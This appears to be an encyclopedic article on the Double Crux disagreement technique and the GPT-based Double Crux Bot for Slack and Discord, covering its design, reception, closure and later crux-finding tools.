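A crux is a belief that someone's conclusion depends on, so that giving up the belief would change their mind about the conclusion. A double crux is a crux for both people in a disagreement. LessWrong's reference entry *Double-Crux* gives the example of two people who disagree about whether a lake is safe to swim in because only one believes it contains crocodiles. Either would change their mind about swimming if the other persuaded them about the crocodiles.

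In a CFAR handbook chapter also called *Double Crux*, Sabien gives a more formal definition. Two people who disagree about a statement A look for a statement B that they also disagree about and that could change either one's mind about A. The bot's team used nearly the same definition, in which one person believes a claim and the other denies it. The believer would give up the claim, or become much less confident in it, on learning that the crux was true. The denier would move toward believing the claim on learning that the crux was false.

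*Announcing the Double Crux Bot* gives the example of two colleagues who disagree about whether their organisation should have a code of conduct. The opponent thinks a code could do harm if nobody enforces it well, while the supporter thinks it would improve the culture even without enforcement. The double crux may therefore be whether such codes need enforcement.

Some invented numbers show how this works. Suppose both colleagues expect weak enforcement, and both think the code has a 20% chance of helping if such codes need enforcement and a 90% chance if they do not. The supporter thinks there is a 20% chance that codes need enforcement, and the opponent thinks there is a 90% chance. Each person's overall estimate is the average of the two chances of success, weighted by how likely they think each case is:

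- Supporter: 0.2 × 20% + 0.8 × 90% = 76%
- Opponent: 0.9 × 20% + 0.1 × 90% = 27%

Their estimates are 49 points apart only because they disagree about the crux; they agree about everything else. If they change their minds about the crux, their estimates change as follows.

| What both come to believe | Supporter's estimate | Opponent's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| There is a 50% chance that codes need enforcement | Falls from 76% to 55% | Rises from 27% to 55% |
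| Codes certainly need enforcement | Falls from 76% to 20% | Falls from 27% to 20% |
| Codes certainly do not need enforcement | Rises from 76% to 90% | Rises from 27% to 90% |

Suppose the opponent thinks the code has only a 30% chance of helping even if codes need no enforcement. Evidence about enforcement could persuade the supporter to give up the idea, but it could not raise the opponent's estimate above 30%. Enforcement would be a crux for the supporter alone, and the two would have to look for one they share.

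Sabien counts a session as a success once both people accept the same if-then statements, even if they still disagree about B. By this standard, the colleagues succeed once they agree on how much depends on enforcement. They can then look at what happened in other organisations that had codes but did not enforce them, which is easier to investigate than whether to have a code at all.

One reader of the original essay objected that if B implies A, and not-B implies not-A, then the two statements are equivalent and B cannot explain anything. The essay does describe the ideal case this way, but the example shows that a useful crux can be looser. Whether codes need enforcement strongly affects both estimates but doesn't determine either. Even an equivalent statement could help if it were easier to check.

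### Difficulties with the technique

A statement can meet the definition of a double crux and still be of little use. *The Basic Double Crux pattern*, by Eli Tyre, a CFAR instructor who advised the bot's team, describes a way to find double cruxes. A participant who tried it in one of Tyre's online sessions reported a disagreement about whether advertising was bad overall. The crux they found was how bad its negative parts were, which seemed to the participant to restate the original question.

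Another commenter pointed out that people can call a statement a crux for different reasons. The opponent of the code might oppose it because they believe codes need enforcement. They might also have disliked the code first and formed that belief afterwards, or some earlier experience might have caused both views. Evidence about enforcement would remove the original reason for opposing the code only in the first case. Asking "would you change your mind if this were false?" does not distinguish these cases, because people may not know how they came to hold a belief. Sabien accepts that two people may settle B and then find that one of them has not changed their mind about A, but he still counts this as progress because they will understand each other better.

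It is also unclear how much of the benefit comes from cruxes. A reader of the original essay suggested the technique might work mainly by giving people something to do other than try to win. Tyre half agrees with a similar view, that habits such as curiosity and checking one's understanding matter most. In *Some things I think about Double Crux and related topics*, Tyre attributes about 60% of the technique's power to being specific. But Tyre also thinks a chain of double cruxes can be an unusually efficient way to work through a disagreement.

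Sabien says in the handbook that Double Crux had met with "some preliminary success" but had not yet been formally studied. The bot's team was therefore automating a method whose benefits were supported mostly by the experience of people who taught and used it.

### How the bot ran a session

The team's reason for building the bot was that double crux is easier with a facilitator, and people rarely have access to one outside a rationality workshop. Tyre's pattern, from which the team said it drew a lot of inspiration, gives the facilitator four tasks. In the dispute over the code of conduct, they would be:

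1. Restate the opponent's point, that a code may do harm without enforcement, and check that this is what they mean.
2. Ask whether the opponent would accept the code if it turned out to work without enforcement.
3. Ask whether the supporter thinks that codes need enforcement.
4. Ask whether the supporter would change their mind if codes did need it.

If the answers are yes, yes, no and yes, the facilitator has found a double crux and can begin again with the new claim. In real conversations, though, people tend to explain themselves in many paragraphs, and the facilitator has to reduce these to a short statement that keeps everything important and that the speaker accepts. Tyre says each step might take fifteen minutes.

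The bot offered this kind of help on Slack and Discord, two group chat services. A user started a session by typing "/doublecrux" followed by the names of the two participants, and another command ended it. During the session, a version of GPT, OpenAI's family of language models, acted as the facilitator. The team had explained the general scheme to the model in much the same terms as in the announcement. The model was meant to help the participants make their reasoning explicit and find the point on which the decision depended. It did not let them negotiate or work out a solution, because they were supposed to do that afterwards.

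This restriction has a drawback in the team's own example. If the colleagues discover that they disagree about enforcement, they could agree to adopt a code and enforce it without settling whether an unenforced code would work. A human mediator might suggest this at once. But a bot that suggested compromises too early could stop people from finding out what they disagreed about.

Typing to a bot was much less involved than the sessions Tyre runs. For real disagreements, Tyre prefers to set aside at least four hours. Most of that time goes to dealing with defensiveness and other emotional reactions, or to translating one person's way of thinking into the other's. A language model could help with the translation, but it would have had fewer cues that someone was upset, since it saw only what they typed.

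The team published the bot's code so that others could run their own copies. According to the code's public page, *Double Crux Bot* (sofvanh, 2023), the bot relied heavily on InterLab, a toolkit from the Alignment of Complex Systems Research Group (ACS), which Epistea also supported. ACS's *InterLab* describes software for experiments in which AI agents interact with each other or with people. The software can give agents a memory and keep detailed logs, so that researchers can trace where a conversation went wrong. ACS also proposed another way to search for cruxes with language models, in which a group of AI agents would take sides in a dispute and explore the arguments. People could then use the result to understand the disagreement or run a better meeting.

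### Disputes it suited

The team recommended the bot for people who were trying to build something together but disagreed about what they were building. Its examples were where to hold an event, whether to recycle, and what an organisation's goals for the next year should be. It considered the bot less useful for conflicts of needs or interests, for personal ethics and values, and for very technical or abstract subjects.

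A reader thought these limits contradicted the code of conduct example, since a code of conduct can easily involve both values and competing interests. A team member, sanyer, replied that the colleagues in the example both wanted a better workplace and disagreed only about how to get one. The limits were meant for other cases, such as a colleague who did not care about a safe workplace. sanyer added that the team would probably change the example if it was unclear, but the example remained in the announcement.

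The reply removes the contradiction, but two people who disagree about a code of conduct or their organisation's goals often do not know whether they want the same things. They might need a session to find out, so they could not use the team's advice to decide whether to start one. The team would have helped users more by telling them what to do if a session revealed a conflict of values.

The limit on technical subjects is easier to apply to a bot. A reader of the handbook chapter described a double crux practice discussion that was like asking whether a surgeon was operating correctly when nobody present knew any medicine. The participants searched for cruxes among their existing beliefs when they would have done better to consult a book or a specialist. The same could happen with a bot that only asks people what they think.

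### Reception and closure

The team released a test version of the bot on 9 January 2024, about six weeks after the residency ended. In the announcement, they thanked Kulveit for mentorship and Tyre for advice, and named Damon Sasi among the people who had taught them double crux. All three were on Epistea's list of mentors, so the team received the kind of expert help that Epistea had promised. They also thanked Kaj Sotala for help with the bot's instructions.

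The few responses were friendly. One reader asked for dialogues that had gone particularly well, and sanyer posted two, one about tea and one about biking. These could show how a session worked, but a simple conversation about tea is little evidence of how the bot would handle a dispute that mattered to the people in it. Another reader installed the bot, found waiting for its replies "a bit frictiony", and suggested sending each reply in pieces as the model produced it. Others wanted to use it on Telegram or during a podcast, but it worked only on Slack and Discord.

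In April 2024 the team opened a Discord server where people could try the bot without installing it. The public code seems to have changed little, if at all, after the release. As of January 2025, the last recorded update was from the day before the announcement, two people had bookmarked the code with a star, and one had made a copy to work on. These numbers do not measure use of the bot, since most users would have had no reason to visit the code's page.

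The team stopped hosting the bot in May 2025, after about 16 months. On 18 July 2025 they added a note to the announcement saying that they no longer actively maintained the bot, though the code was still available. They did not give a reason.

At the release, the team said they wanted feedback to judge how useful the bot was and what further work it needed, but they do not appear to have published any usage figures or an evaluation. This was a missed opportunity, given the dispute about measuring the residency's results, because a bot is easier to test than a person's general ability to think. The team could have asked pairs to estimate their chances of being right before and after a session, and compared them with pairs who talked without the bot. Since two people can agree on something false, the test would have needed questions whose answers could be checked later, to show whether the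 bot made people more accurate as well as more likely to agree.

### Later tools for finding cruxes

When a reader asked about using the bot on a podcast, sanyer recommended a prompt that Tilman Bayer had written at a hackathon in 2025. Bayer used Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking model to extract double cruxes from the text of a debate. This method avoids the waiting and needs no cooperation from the debaters, but the model has to infer what would change their minds, whereas the bot could ask them. The method also did not meet the reader's need for something to use in a live conversation.

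*Finding cruxes in T3C* presents a prototype for larger groups. It extends Talk to the City, a tool that uses language models to summarise what many people say about a subject. For each topic, a model writes a statement intended to divide the speakers as evenly as possible and assigns each speaker to one side. The software then compares pairs of statements to find those on which opinions diverge most.

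These "crux claims" may not be cruxes in CFAR's sense, because a statement can divide a group evenly without anyone's conclusion depending on it. When its developer tried the prototype on essays about AI, it wrongly attributed to the writer Katja Grace the view that working on AI capabilities is crucial for learning about alignment. Grace had included that view in a list of other people's arguments, and could have corrected the error in a live session.

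Some newer tools do things that the Double Crux Bot did not. *TruthSplit* (2026) describes a system that takes an argument and shows how the same claim can lead to different conclusions under different worldviews. It identifies conflicting values as well as differing assumptions, so it may help with disputes for which the bot's team did not recommend the bot. However, it analyses a text and does not mediate between two people. *LLM Engine*, from Harvard's Applied Social Media Lab, puts AI agents into group conversations on services including Slack and Zoom, with real-time transcription. That is closer to what the podcast reader wanted, though its agents have broader purposes, such as encouraging civility and reflection.

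### Other projects from the residency

No other public work appears to credit the 2023 residency. There were probably other projects, since Epistea had planned for at least four teams. A team could have developed a workshop, for example, without publishing a page about it. Others may have published their work without mentioning the residency.
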